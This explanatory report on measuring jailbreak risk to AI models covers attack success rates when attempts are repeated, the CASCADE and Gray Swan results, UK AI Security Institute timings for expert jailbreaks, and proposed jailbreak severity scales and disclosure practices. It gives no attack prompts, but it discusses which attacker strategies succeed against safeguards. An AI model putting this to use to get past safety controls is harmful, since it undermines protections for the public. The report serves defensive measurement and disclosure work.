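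Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks nearly always work and others never do. In the extreme case, an average of 1.4% could mean that 14 attacks in 1,000 always succeed and the rest always fail. An attacker who repeated one randomly chosen attack 100 times would then have a 1.4% chance of succeeding, while one who tried 100 different attacks would have about a 76% chance.

The *CASCADE* experiments show how much treating repeated tries as independent can overestimate the number of harmful answers. GPT-4o was asked 100 plain harmful questions five times each, and it gave a harmful answer to 7 of them at least once. If that result reflected an independent chance of about 1.4% per try, 80 tries per question would have produced harmful answers to about 69 of the 100. The actual number was 11, because the model refused most of the questions however often it was asked.

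The attacker's skill also matters. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. At that rate, a person making 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but successes would probably be spread much more evenly if everyone had the same chance with each message.

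The 76% may therefore be much too high for a beginner who repeats the same few ideas, and too low for an expert who learns from each refusal. Account bans also lower the figure, and an attacker who needs help with every step of making a weapon has to succeed many times.

### How the effort has changed

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reported that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The institute still broke every system it tested.

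Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The most protected subjects and systems took the longest, as one would expect if developers' work on safeguards makes the difference.

Models' general capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (*R*² = 0.097), so developers have to build that resistance deliberately. FAR.AI's results fit this pattern. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic had introduced by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025.

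The institute's figures are in hours and apply to skilled people who can adapt, while FAR.AI's main figures are in dollars and apply to a program that guesses at random. Seven hours of an expert's time might cost about $1,000, far less than $14,000, but few people have that expertise. The talk is also a year old, and both attackers and defenders have improved since.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

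If every system has some jailbreak, people learn little from finding another unless they know how much harm it makes possible. Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe that harm in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to export controls on Claude Fable 5.

After bringing the model back, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the combined score for four things:

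- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if a narrow jailbreak exposes a serious flaw in widely used software.

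Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new and dangerous, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

This makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it also means that a jailbreak can count as less severe because other companies have released capable models with weak safeguards. If four models can all help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can already do, although the four together may be very dangerous. A government would also need to consider their combined danger.

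In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capability it gives an attacker. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A shared scale would let companies, outside researchers and governments compare jailbreaks without first having to agree on what "universal" means.

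A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix them once they know about them. Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose researchers find many such jailbreaks. Anthropic does accept reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, but when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, all of those companies need to hear about it.
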